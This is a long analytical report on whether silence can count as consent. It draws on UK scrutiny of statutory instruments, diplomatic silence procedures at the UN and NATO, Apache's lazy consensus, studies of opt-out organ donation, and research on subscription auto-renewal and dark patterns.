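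The committees do read the instruments and find problems in a noticeable minority. But neither committee can annul an instrument, and a critical report does not stop the 40 days from running. Members do not always wait for a report before objecting. In April 2024, MPs tabled prayers against two instruments on checks of food, animals and plants. The Joint Committee did not criticise both for poor legislative practice until the session that began that July.

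These records fit a third explanation better than the first two, which is that people read the instruments and some object, but they cannot get a vote or cannot win it. Many instruments are uncontroversial, such as those laid in October 2025 on speed limits on the M32 motorway and the recognition of a veterinary degree. Spending half an hour on each of 500 such instruments would take 250 hours a year, which is a good argument for a silence rule but a weaker one for letting the government decide which of the other instruments MPs may vote on.

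The Hansard Society, an independent research organisation, has made this criticism for years. In *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, its researchers Fox and Fowler (2021) noted that ministers had scheduled debates on negative instruments on three successive days just before the session ended. They argued that the debates improved the government's record but also showed how the government's control of parliamentary time weakens scrutiny. The Society's reform proposals included letting MPs suggest changes to an instrument before approving it, and letting the Lords ask ministers and MPs to reconsider (PoliticsHome, 2024).

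A minister defended the present system in June 2025 while opposing a private member's bill on statutory instruments. She argued in Hansard's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2025) that governments need flexibility, balanced by clear information about why an instrument is necessary, and pointed to better training for civil servants. Better information would help the committees without giving backbenchers a vote.

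In Hansard's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026), a Lords committee proposed a trial of an extra Tuesday sitting for delegated legislation and a normal limit of 60 minutes on debates in the main chamber. The trial would be reviewed in spring 2027. One peer feared that the limit could shut down debate on the most serious instruments, and recalled that a debate on banning the group Palestine Action had taken three or four hours.

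## Case reports from diplomacy and open-source projects

In many international organisations, a single objection is enough to block a text, whereas British MPs need a majority to stop an instrument. The chair sends every member the text and a deadline, and the text passes if no member objects in time. Diplomats call this a silence procedure and call objecting "breaking silence". Open-source software projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, have a looser version called lazy consensus.

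### From circulation to adoption

The UN General Assembly relied on a silence procedure when the COVID-19 pandemic kept it from meeting in 2020. It also adopted that procedure by silence. Its president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, circulated the proposal on 24 March, and none of the 193 member states had objected by noon on 27 March.

Under the United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president of the General Assembly consults a steering committee, then sends every state the draft, any information about its cost, and the exact deadline for objections, at least 72 hours later. A state objects by emailing him a letter or diplomatic note. If no state objects, he writes to confirm that the Assembly has adopted the text. If any state does, he announces that the silence is broken, and can send the draft back to its sponsors or to a mediator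 for more talks. A revised draft goes through the same procedure with a new deadline.

A state that stays silent can still record its disagreement by submitting a statement of its position within two weeks after the deadline. The UN posts these statements on its website for delegates. Silence therefore means only that a government can accept the text.

The Council of the EU uses its version, the simplified written procedure, mostly for routine texts, such as replies to questions from members of the European Parliament, appointments to two advisory committees, and decisions to consult other institutions. The Council's *Rules of procedure of the Council* gives faster adoption of these texts as a reason for revising the procedure. National ambassadors examine the replies and appointments first, so governments have usually already seen what their silence approves. The Council's *Outcome of the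 simplified written procedure* (2025) records that no government objected to a batch of replies by the deadline. The Council was still handling replies this way in July 2026, according to its *Simplified written procedure* (2026).

### NATO and the defence of Turkey

In early 2003 the United States was preparing for war in Iraq and asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. Sixteen of the 19 allies agreed. France, Germany and Belgium thought it was too early, because planning could imply that they accepted a war while UN inspectors were still trying to disarm Iraq peacefully. NATO's secretary-general, Lord Robertson, said the dispute was about when to plan, not whether to.

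On Thursday 6 February, Robertson put the proposal under a silence procedure. The German broadcaster DW reported that the allies had until 10 a.m. on Monday to object. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded news service, he did this to force a decision, because planning would begin unless the three dissenters formally objected. Silence procedures usually confirm an agreement, but Robertson used this one to make opponents state their opposition.

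Three members broke silence on Monday morning, according to NATO's chronology (2003). RFE/RL (2003) reported formal objections from France, Germany and Belgium. DW's *Two NATO States Block Turkey Aid Plan* (2003) described a veto by France and Belgium with Germany's explicit support. The difference did not affect the result, since one objection was enough.

Robertson called a fifth emergency meeting about Turkey's defence and soon offered a new proposal focused on Turkey's defensive needs. The deadlock ended on 16 February in a different body, the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's military structures in 1966. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Germany and Belgium gave way after 13 hours of talks.

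The objections delayed the planning by only six days, partly because the other allies could take the decision in a body where France had no vote. Objecting also had political consequences that the rules do not mention. Robertson reportedly accused the three governments of endangering NATO's integrity, and *Staying on Course*, from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian research institute, describes stopping a silence procedure as "not done". A government with a milder objection might have kept quiet to avoid a public quarrel, so even an ally that had read the proposal carefully could be silent without agreeing.

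### One phrase in the UN's anniversary declaration

In June 2020 the General Assembly was trying to finish a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. The ambassadors of Qatar and Sweden had led the negotiations, and Muhammad-Bande put their final draft under a silence procedure. He extended the deadline twice, by a day each time, to noon on 24 June.

Britain then broke silence on behalf of itself, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. They objected to the words "to realise our shared vision for a common future" and wanted the text to refer instead to a "better future" as envisaged in the UN Charter. Several sources told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, that the objectors thought the original phrase resembled the Chinese Communist Party's language. In its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*, UNA-UK replied that the phrase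 had been common in UN documents for decades.

UNA-UK also described the six objectors as opposing 187 of the UN's 193 members, which counts every silent state as a supporter of the phrase. Some probably did support it, and China, backed by Russia, Pakistan and Syria, asked for a meeting after the objection. But a state that disliked the phrase had no need to object once Britain had, and most governments may not have cared either way.

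Muhammad-Bande proposed a reference to "the common future of present and coming generations" instead, with a deadline of 6 p.m. on 26 June. Nobody objected to the new wording, but a sentence on climate change caused a problem. His letters mention only a concern raised by "one Member State". In The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text*, diplomats said that the United States, which was leaving the Paris climate agreement, had broken silence over a reference to it. One of them worried that the longer the talks went on, the more likely someone was to reopen another part of the text.

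On Friday 3 July, Muhammad-Bande (2020) circulated a version that referred to "applicable State commitments to the Paris Agreement", and gave states until Monday afternoon to object. He later extended the deadline by a day so that they could consult. This time nobody objected, and he announced agreement on 7 July, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

The procedure made governments negotiate over wording that a majority could otherwise have imposed on them. Governments took about two weeks from the first extension to settle two sentences, and the change to the second was substantive. UNA-UK warned that the new climate wording could give the impression that the Paris Agreement consisted only of the commitments each state had set for itself.

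### A veto for every state

The General Assembly normally decides by majority vote or by consensus. While it could not meet, the UN said that voting was not technically possible. That left only consensus, so any state could block any text.

A Russian draft resolution on the pandemic failed under the UN General Assembly's silence procedure. It called for solidarity, but also for an end to trade wars and to sanctions that the Security Council had not approved. Diplomats said that the European Union, Britain, the United States and Ukraine objected, according to The Day's *UN adopts resolution urging global cooperation on COVID-19*. The Assembly's president, Muhammad-Bande, had extended the deadline to 7 April but ended the procedure on 2 April. He told members that talks with several delegations had shown that more time would not help (Muhammad-Bande, 2020). A revised draft also failed, on 22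 April.

In June, a proposal to let the Assembly vote without meeting was itself put to a silence procedure, and at least one state objected (United Nations, 2020). A single government could therefore keep its veto by blocking the proposal to replace it. The Assembly adopted a different rule that November, once it could meet in person. Under the terms the United Nations describes, a text in a future emergency will still pass if nobody objects within 72 hours. An objection will lead to a remote vote, so one state can force a decision but cannot determine the outcome alone.

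Despite these disputes, a great deal of business went through. Muhammad-Bande told the Assembly in September that it had adopted more than 70 resolutions. The United Nations' official record, *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions adopted* (2020), lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions. Eighteen of the resolutions finance peacekeeping missions or their support bases, and many of the decisions postpone meetings or fill posts. These matters were routine but not small, since the peacekeeping budget for the year was $6.5 billion.

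The list leaves out drafts that failed, so it doesn't show how often states broke silence. Even a complete count would understate disagreement, because sponsors have little reason to circulate a text they know someone will block. The NATO and anniversary declaration cases are well documented because they went wrong, and journalists are more likely to write about a broken silence than about a budget that passed.

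### Why silence means more among diplomats

A silence procedure works best in a small group whose members have staff to read the texts, can object easily, and can each block a proposal alone. NATO in 2003 came close to meeting these conditions. Meeting deadlines on military planning was a central part of an ambassador's job, so a government with a strong objection was very likely to raise it.

The UN is much larger, and some of its members have far fewer diplomats to read the drafts. On 30 June 2020, the Assembly adopted 21 resolutions by silence. The president had sent out at least four of them on Saturday 27 June, so the weekend took up about half of the time for objections. The UN's rules also let the Assembly act on an unedited English text in extraordinary circumstances. A small delegation could hardly have studied all 21 resolutions in three days and would have had to trust the committee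 that had already negotiated them. Its silence was therefore better evidence about the committee's work than about whether the delegation had read the drafts.

### Lazy consensus at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, which provides legal and technical support to open-source projects, describes a practice called lazy consensus. A contributor announces a plan on the project's public mailing list, waits, and goes ahead if nobody objects. The foundation says the wait is usually 72 hours, to allow for members who are busy or live in other time zones. It advises anyone who objects to give a legitimate reason and be willing to discuss alternatives. The Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organisation, gives an example with a seven-day wait in *Lazy Consensus* and recommends the method for decisions that have little impact or are easy to revise.

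Apache's guide for new projects suggests lazy consensus for routine work such as updating a website or improving documentation. It requires a formal vote to release software or to add a committer (someone with the right to change the project's code). In Apache's votes, +1 means yes and −1 means no. The table lists the main rules published by the Apache Software Foundation.

| Decision | What it needs | Can one person block it? |
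|---|---|---|
| Code change under lazy consensus | No objection by the deadline | Yes, with a technical reason |
| Code change put to an ordinary vote | Three +1 votes and no −1 | Yes, with a technical reason |
| Release of a software package | At least three +1 votes from the project's management committee, and more +1 than −1 | No |
| Procedural question | More +1 than −1 votes | No |

At Apache, a person who vetoes a code change must give a technical reason for the veto to count, for example that the change creates a security hole or slows the program down. Nobody can override a justified veto, so the change cannot go ahead until the objector withdraws it. UN members did not have to justify their objections this way, and the six governments could hold up a declaration over a phrase that resembled another country's slogans. Apache's requirement makes objecting a little more work, but the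 author learns what to fix.

Projects that require other people to review every code change before it is merged cannot use lazy consensus for code. In such a project, a +1 implies that the voter has tested the change and found it good, which silence cannot imply.

Apache also distinguishes silence on a mailing list from silence in a room. In a traditional consensus meeting, such as a Quaker one, a moderator asks whether everyone agrees and takes silence as agreement. The people in the room have at least heard the question. According to *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), silence is not a practical measure of agreement for impatient programmers who decide things by email, so projects count votes when a decision is important and hard to reverse. Voters can also cast fractional votes to express views that silence would hide, such as a −0.9 from someone who strongly dislikes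 a proposal but will not block it.

When a project's members have drifted away, lazy consensus lets every change through because nobody is left to object, but a release still needs three committee members to vote for it. An unread change can enter the code but should not reach users in an official release without some express approval. The vote is only a partial check, because voters may test the package as a whole without reading each change.

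The guide for new projects, also from the Apache Software Foundation, lists "Silence misread as agreement" as a common mistake because silence may hide confusion or apathy. It advises projects to ask for feedback and encourages longer voting periods for complex or contentious proposals. The warning suggests that experienced members have seen the problem, but nobody seems to have counted how many changes went through because the one person who understood the code had left or was on holiday.

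Apache's mailing lists are public, so a researcher could make that count by collecting the proposals that invoked lazy consensus and recording how many got no reply and how many the project later reversed. Comparing proposals posted just before Christmas with those from an ordinary week would show whether holidays affect either number. The count would still miss bad changes that nobody noticed.

### Objections after the deadline

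In many Apache projects, people can still object after the deadline. Some committers make routine changes without asking first and reverse them if someone complains. Jakarta, an Apache project, formally adopted this approach to avoid voting on every change. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, any member of the project's management committee could veto a change after it was made and require the person who made it to reverse it. Members were supposed to discuss potentially controversial changes beforehand.

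A late objection has much less effect at the UN, where the government can publish a statement of its position but the resolution stands. Software projects can accept late objections more readily because they keep earlier versions of their code, so removing a recent change may take a few minutes. Whether silence really meant agreement matters less when a decision is this easy to reverse, and ease of reversal matters for AI agents too.

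A change gets harder to reverse as other people build on it. Apache OpenOffice tells its contributors that lazy consensus depends on people watching the work as it happens, and that objecting "too far down the road will cause upset". By then, removing one person's change may break several other people's work. After a release, the project can correct its own code, but it cannot remove the faulty version from the computers of everyone who installed it.

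## Population studies of opt-out organ donation

In organ donation, a person who stayed silent can no longer explain why. Under an opt-in rule, doctors need consent from the person during life or from the family afterwards. Under an opt-out rule, also called presumed or deemed consent, a person who never objected counts as willing. Governments adopt opt-out rules because many people who would like to donate never sign up. *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation* (Abadie and Gay, 2004) cites a 1993 poll in which 69% of Americans wanted to donate after death but only 28% had given permission on a licence or card.

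Opt-out laws matter less in practice than their wording suggests, because doctors in most opt-out countries still ask the family and accept a refusal. This arrangement is known as soft opt-out, whereas hard opt-out gives the family no veto. *Spanish Model Donation & Transplantation* (2025), a presentation on Spain's widely admired system, states that relatives "always have the final veto".

### Registered consent and actual donors

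In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group was told to imagine living in a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and a second in a state where everyone was a donor unless they declined. A third group chose with no default. *In the Literature* (2005), published in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, reports that 42% agreed to be donors under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

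The group with no default answered much like the opt-out group, which suggests that some people who kept the opt-in default were already willing to donate. Changing the default took one click, so effort can hardly explain the gap between the opt-in and opt-out groups. The journal described it as troubling that the form of the question seemed to outweigh people's preferences. However, the choice was hypothetical, and no relatives could object.

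Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, give the averages as 98% consent in seven opt-out countries and about 15% in four opt-in ones. Much of this gap, which people often cite as proof of what a default can do, comes from how consent is defined. The opt-out figure counts everyone who has not objected, even people who have never heard of the policy, so a country that switches to opt-out reaches nearly 100% on the first day.

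Few of these people will ever be donors, because a donor usually has to die in intensive care with usable organs. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that English auditors reviewed 27,865 deaths in intensive care and emergency departments in 2025 and identified 5,714 potential donors. England had 1,207 deceased donors that year. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein found that opt-out raised the rate of actual donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, a gain of about 16%, compared with a sixfold difference in registered consent.

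### Comparing one country with another

Abadie and Gay studied 22 countries from 1993 to 2002. Opt-out countries had 17.3 deceased donors per million people a year and opt-in countries had 14.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. The opt-out countries were somewhat poorer, spent less on health and had more deaths from strokes and road accidents, which are common causes of death among donors. After adjusting for such factors, they estimated that opt-out countries had 25% to 30% more donors.

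They also explained how a law that nobody enforces could still affect donation. In their model, families know roughly what a relative wanted, and registering is slightly unpleasant because it means thinking about death. Families take silence as a lack of enthusiasm in an opt-in country, where keen donors can register, and as acceptance in an opt-out country, where firm objectors can. In one example with the same spread of preferences under both laws, 44% of people become donors under opt-in and 56% under opt-out. Other assumptions make the effect zero or negative.

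Critics of the country comparisons usually point to Spain, which passed an opt-out law in 1979 and later had the world's highest donation rate. Fabre, Murphy and Matesanz (2010), in *Presumed consent*, call that law dormant. Spain kept no register of objectors and did not publicise the law, and its doctors always asked the family. Ten years after the law passed, Spain had about 14 donors per million people, roughly the same as Britain. In 1989 it began placing transplant coordinators in hospitals. Most were intensive-care doctors who worked part-time on donation, looked for potential donors every day and were trained to talk to families. By 2010 the rate had reached 34 or 35 per million, and family refusals had fallen from 30–40% to about 15%.

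Matesanz directed Spain's transplant organisation and had played a major part in it since its founding in 1989, so he was partly crediting his own work. Still, the dates fit his account much better than they fit the idea that the law was responsible. Consent also explained only part of the difference between Spain and Britain. Fabre and colleagues calculated that if Britain had cut refusals to the Spanish level overnight, it would have reached only 18 or 19 donors per million. Spain had more than three times as many intensive-care beds per person as Britain.

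Abadie and Gay's estimate stayed large when they left Spain out, so Spain alone does not refute it. But Spain does show that their data could miss the effect of hospital organisation, which is hard to measure. Only Sweden changed its law during the ten years they studied, so they had little chance to compare donation in the same country before and after a change. More recent rankings have the same problem. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* notes that eight of the ten countries with the most deceased donation in 2022 had opt-out systems, but that governments usually introduce such systems together with other changes.

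### Countries that switched

Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales for years before and after they switched to opt-out, so each country served as its own comparison. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch brought no detectable further increase. Its estimated effect was a fall of 1.7%, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.6% to a rise of 3.5%. Even the top of that range is far below the 25% in the older comparison. The yearly rise in the odds did not speed up after the switch either.

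However, only five of 39 opt-out countries had usable data, and the study had no comparison group of countries that kept opt-in. If donation in one of the five was about to level off for other reasons, the method could miss a benefit of switching. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched with 18 that did not. The table gives the estimated yearly change in donors per million people. An asterisk marks results unlikely to be due to chance.

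| Country | Opt-out began | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.7 | −3.8 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.2* | −4.9 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.9* | −3.6 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.3* | −7.4* |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.6 | −2.2* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.6 | −5.6* |
| Average | | +1.2 | −4.6* |

On average, deceased donation rose by 7%, which could be chance, while living donation, mostly of kidneys, fell by 29%. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that people think an opt-out law has solved the shortage and so feel less need to give a kidney while alive. Their surveys and experiments support this. The national figures are weaker evidence, because the fall was statistically significant individually only in the three countries that switched during the pandemic, when hospitals had good reason to postpone surgery on healthy volunteers.

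The averages also hide large differences, for which Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026) offer one explanation in *Opt In?*. In their data, opt-out laws are associated with more donation only where governments enforce them strictly and limit the family's veto. Wales does not fit this pattern well, since families there can still refuse. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), was more favourable to opt-out laws but called them one factor among many and also urged investment in hospitals.

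### Wales, England, Scotland and the Netherlands

Wales switched more than four years before the pandemic, so its results are the easiest to interpret. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports 61% consent in the first 18 months, up from 45.8% in 2014/15. But consent was unusually low in 2014/15, and it also rose in the rest of the UK, from 58.6% to 63.1%. Better evidence came later from Madden, Collett and colleagues (2020), who found in *The effect on consent rates for deceased organ donation in Wales* that by the end of their study the odds of consent were about twice as high as in England, after adjusting for differences between the cases. They saw no change for donors who died after their hearts stopped, as opposed to those declared brain-dead. The Welsh consent rate peaked at 79% in 2018/19.

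England hoped for a similar gain. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* cites a forecast that opt-out could save 700 lives a year there. Instead, the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,043 in 2020, and in 2025 it was still 16% lower than in 2019. The table uses figures from Jansen and colleagues to show the share of approached families who agreed to donation.

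| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 68% | 69% | 66% | 61% | 57% |
| Netherlands | 42% | 48% | 60% | 61% | 56% |

The pandemic can explain the sudden drop in English donors in 2020, but it does not easily explain why consent kept falling for years. The government's evaluators thought the law was an unlikely cause. Jansen and colleagues point to declining public opinion of the National Health Service, which fell alongside consent. Any two measures that fall over the same period will correlate, so this is only a possible explanation. Scotland switched to opt-out a year into the pandemic and shows no clear change in deceased donors.

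The rise in Dutch consent from 42% to 60% under the opt-out law came largely from a change in whom doctors approached. The Netherlands asked every adult to register a choice and recorded those who did not reply as having "no objection". Doctors then stopped approaching many families of people who had registered a no, so fewer likely refusals were counted. Among all potential donors, consent rose only from about 34% in 2017–19 to 36% in 2022–25, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper's summary table appears to swap these two periods; the order here follows its yearly totals.) The country still had a record 360 donors in 2024, helped by new ways of preserving organs, donation after euthanasia and an unusually large number of potential donors.

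### What families make of a silent yes

Families agree to organ donation much less often when consent is deemed than when their relative opted in. The Organ Donation Joint Working Group's *A Bolder, Braver Approach for Organ Donation in the UK* (2026) reports that in 2024/25, 87% of families agreed when the relative had opted in, but only 48% when consent was deemed. The following year, families refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases where deemed consent applied, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs the UK's organ donation service. Families also overruled 167 people who had said yes.

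Some of this gap would exist however the law treated silence, because people who register probably come from families that already favour donation and have often talked about it at home. But Dallacker and colleagues also cite experiments in which people judged a presumed wish to donate to be weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. Relatives cannot tell from silence whether the person agreed, never got round to objecting or did not know about the law, and that uncertainty can make refusing seem safer.

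This complicates Abadie and Gay's model, in which silence under opt-out reassures the family. The model assumes that people can register only an objection. Britain also kept its opt-in register, and 40% of England's population is on it, so a family may reasonably notice that their relative never said yes. The Dutch register lets people record a yes too, and families there also refuse donation in more than half of "no objection" cases.

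The Dutch figures also suggest that many people in England who have registered no decision object to donation. When the Netherlands pressed every adult to choose, 31% said no. In England, where nobody has to reply, 4% have opted out and 56% have registered nothing. If the English held the same views as the Dutch, 31 in every 100 would refuse when made to choose. Only 4 have opted out, so the other 27 would be among the 56 who have registered nothing, making up nearly half of that group. The two publics may differ, and demanding a decision in the middle of a pandemic may itself have provoked refusals, but an English family that hesitates is not being irrational.

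The family therefore acts as a second, very active check on the silence rule. It can stop a donation that the person would have opposed or one that the person wanted. NHS Blood and Transplant counts all the refusals as lost opportunities. This is right as a count of organs but assumes too much about wishes, because some of the 602 would presumably have refused if asked.

Removing the family's check on donation also carries risk. Brazil introduced a hard opt-out law in February 1997. After protests from the public and doctors, it first made consultation with families mandatory, then repealed the law in October 1998. Britain's working group, by contrast, recommends keeping the law but leaving legal language out of conversations with families and talking instead about what the dead person valued.

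### Whether deemed consent is consent

People who defend opt-out as real consent rely on the freedom to object. Someone who knows the rule, can easily opt out and chooses not to has arguably agreed. The same reasoning appears in *Selectmove*, where silence may bind a person who undertakes to speak, but in organ donation the state set the rule. The argument is weak where people don't know the law or find it harder to say no than yes. In England, most people who opt in do so while applying for a driving licence, but people who object can register that only on a website or in an app. Some people who plan to opt out resent the rule itself, as the title of one interview study shows: *‘It’s like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men’*.

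A second defence treats deemed consent as a prediction of what people want. If most people want to donate, assuming a yes will match more people's wishes than assuming a no. But the two mistakes may not be equally bad. Many people think it worse to take organs from someone who objected than to bury a willing donor, though a patient on the waiting list could fairly reply that the second mistake leads to deaths. Even a prediction that is accurate for a population can be wrong for a particular patient.

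Saunders (2010), in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, avoids the question of what silent people want by appealing to normative consent, the idea that a lack of consent does not matter if refusing would be wrong. Donation after death does the donor little harm and can save several lives, so on this view people have a duty to donate. This is a serious argument for taking organs without consent, but it means dropping the claim that silence expresses a choice, and it makes the right to opt out harder to explain. Fabre and colleagues instead argue that death is a family matter, that in practice the family decides, and that overriding the family would destroy the trust that donation needs.

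### What carries over to other silence rules

In hospitals and well beyond them, a silence rule always raises the number of recorded approvals, so anyone judging such a rule should look at what happens afterwards, such as whether banks will lend against permits approved by default. Silence is also stronger evidence of agreement when people have been asked directly. A Dutch adult who ignored a request to choose has given a little more evidence of agreement than an English adult who never received one.

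The defence of deemed consent as a prediction of what the patient wanted applies much less well to deemed planning approval and AI agents. Doctors have to decide on the available evidence, even if it is poor, because the patient will never answer and the organs will not stay usable while the family searches for a record of the patient's wishes. A planning officer who has missed a deadline, or a user who has stepped away from a screen, can still answer, and one reply would be better evidence than any presumption about what people like them usually want.

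## Experiments and enforcement cases on consumer consent by inaction

Unlike a hospital dealing with a dead donor, a company can ask its customers what they want. But if it treats their silence as agreement to pay, an arrangement lawyers call a negative option, it gets paid whether or not they still want the product.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, describes four forms of negative option plan in its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). Under a prenotification plan, such as a product-of-the-month club, the seller announces the next item and ships it unless the customer declines. In a continuity plan, the customer agrees once to regular deliveries, such as bottled water, which continue until the customer cancels. Automatic renewal extends a subscription when its term ends. A free or cheap trial can turn into a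 paid plan if the customer does nothing.

Recipients of unsolicited goods never agreed to anything, and American law treats mailing the goods, or a bill for them, as an unfair practice. In other cases, customers have agreed to a service but not to an addition to it. On 1 January 1995, Canadian cable companies added a package of channels to existing customers' service and billed them for it by default. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Canada banned the practice in 1999.

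A subscriber who knowingly accepts automatic renewal has agreed in advance what silence will mean, like the offeree described in *Selectmove* who undertakes to speak up if they don't want a contract. But that agreement doesn't show whether the subscriber still wants the service by the twentieth payment.

### When a payment card is replaced

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) tests this using records from a large American card network. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give the subscription company new card details. That month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

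One study covered ten large subscription services and 800,545 accounts whose holders received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% a month around a card replacement. Customers did not seem to be moving their spending to another card, since their grocery and petrol purchases on the account soon returned to normal.

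Subscribers might have kept paying because they were inattentive or because cancelling was a nuisance. Einav and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations with their data, so they built a model of each.

| | Inattention | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in seller's revenue from inertia | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14% to 230% | 17% to 259% |
| Share of the extra revenue removed by requiring a choice every six months | 45% | 48% |

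In the inattention model, subscribers made a real decision in only 18% of months on average. For one service, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, but would have lasted 3.9 months if customers had always been attentive.

This model may overstate unwanted subscriptions because it assumes that everyone makes a considered choice when their card changes. Some people who wanted the service probably just didn't enter the new number. Payments later resumed on about a fifth of the accounts that had gone unpaid for at least two months.

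Even so, the 18% figure gives a rough idea of how little we can infer from one month's silence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 subscribers want to leave, and 18 of them notice and cancel. Of the 982 who stay silent, 82 still want to leave, which is 8.4%, only slightly below the original 10%.

### Customers who expect their own inertia

A newspaper experiment shows that many people anticipate this problem. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026, *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*) tested trial offers on 1,389,869 readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper between May and August 2018. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended automatically. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. Readers could cancel only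 by phone, letter, email or a contact page.

Readers offered automatic renewal were 35% less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period. Those who subscribed tended to stay subscribed, so for several months this group spent more days subscribed than the other group, but after about a year the lead had reversed. Subscribers who stayed on through automatic renewal barely used the website. Over the trial and the following 20 months, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%.

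With automatic renewal, the newspaper lost subscribers but took in about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw an offer. By month 16, that revenue difference could have been due to chance.

Miller and colleagues estimate that roughly half of readers are inert, and that an inert reader has an 81–85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. At the 85% rate, 38% of inert readers who want to cancel would still be paying six months later. Most inert readers (83–92%) know they are inert, and many therefore avoid the offer. These estimates depend on a model that sorts people into a few simple types, and only 6,196 of the readers subscribed. The falls in sign-ups are more reliable because they come from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups.

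The experiment also shows that inertia does not simply double a seller's income, because automatic renewal deters some people from subscribing. Einav and colleagues took the subscribers as given, so they could not count the people who were deterred. Exploiting inertia may hurt a newspaper that wants lifelong readers, but it is less risky for a company that expects to sell to each customer only once.

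Readers who wrongly expected to cancel on time were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. The offer therefore disproportionately attracted people whose later silence was especially poor evidence of what they wanted.

### The case for automatic renewal

Automatic renewal also helps customers. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, as saying that it can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service. A household whose burglar alarm stops working because someone missed a renewal email may suffer far more than one that pays for a newspaper nobody reads.

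Rijo writes that automatic renewal appeals to sellers because subscribers who must reconfirm every month "will sometimes forget and sometimes reconsider." Automatic renewal is useful to customers who might forget to reconfirm and lose a service they value. But a customer who reconsiders and leaves loses nothing, so only the seller benefits from preventing that.

The case is weaker for trials, because the customer has not yet decided that the product is worth its full price. A trial could help people discover that they like the product, but Miller and colleagues estimate that a four-week trial persuaded only about 0.1% of those who took it to stay at full price. Readers whose trial ended automatically could renew through a link in an email, so continuing took little extra work.

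### Who designs the request

Sellers can also influence how many people object. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested this with "dark patterns", interfaces designed to confuse or manipulate users. They told American adults taking a survey that they had been signed up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. Participants then had to accept or decline the plan, and learned only afterwards that it was fictitious.

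Strahilevitz (2022) told California's privacy regulator that 11% of participants accepted when the screen offered a plain choice. Acceptance rose to 26% with a mildly manipulative version, which offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" beside "Other options" and made anyone who chose the second state that they did not wish to protect their data. It reached 42% with a more aggressive version that added extra screens and countdown timers, but this version also annoyed people and led 11% to quit the survey. The mild version produced no such backlash, so a seller could use it without much fear of losing customers.

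A second experiment, with 3,777 people, included a trick question asking whether participants would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of those who saw the question accepted the plan, but only half of those who accepted knew they had. Price made little difference, with 19.8% of people accepting at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a gap that could be due to chance.

These experiments show that a designer can get approvals without changing what people want. They do not measure silence directly, because participants had to click. Silence is easier to produce, since a seller only has to make the warning easy to miss or the cancellation page hard to find. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that sellers can also choose the length of a trial for its effect on customers' attention.

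When the party that gains from silence also designs the request, silence is weak evidence of agreement, because that party can raise the share of objectors who say nothing, or P(silent | objects) in Bayes' rule. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a company that keeps whichever screen earns the most may end up with a confusing one. A seller can make silence more informative by sending a clear reminder with a one-click way to cancel, but it gives up some revenue by doing so.

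### European limits on silent consent

Under Article 27 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011), consumers owe nothing for unsolicited goods or services, and their failure to respond is not consent. Article 22 requires sellers to get express consent for any charge beyond the main price. If the seller relied on a pre-ticked box instead, the consumer can get the extra money back.

The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to personal data in *Planet49* (2019). People entering an online lottery saw a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to track their browsing for advertising. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because the user might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box.

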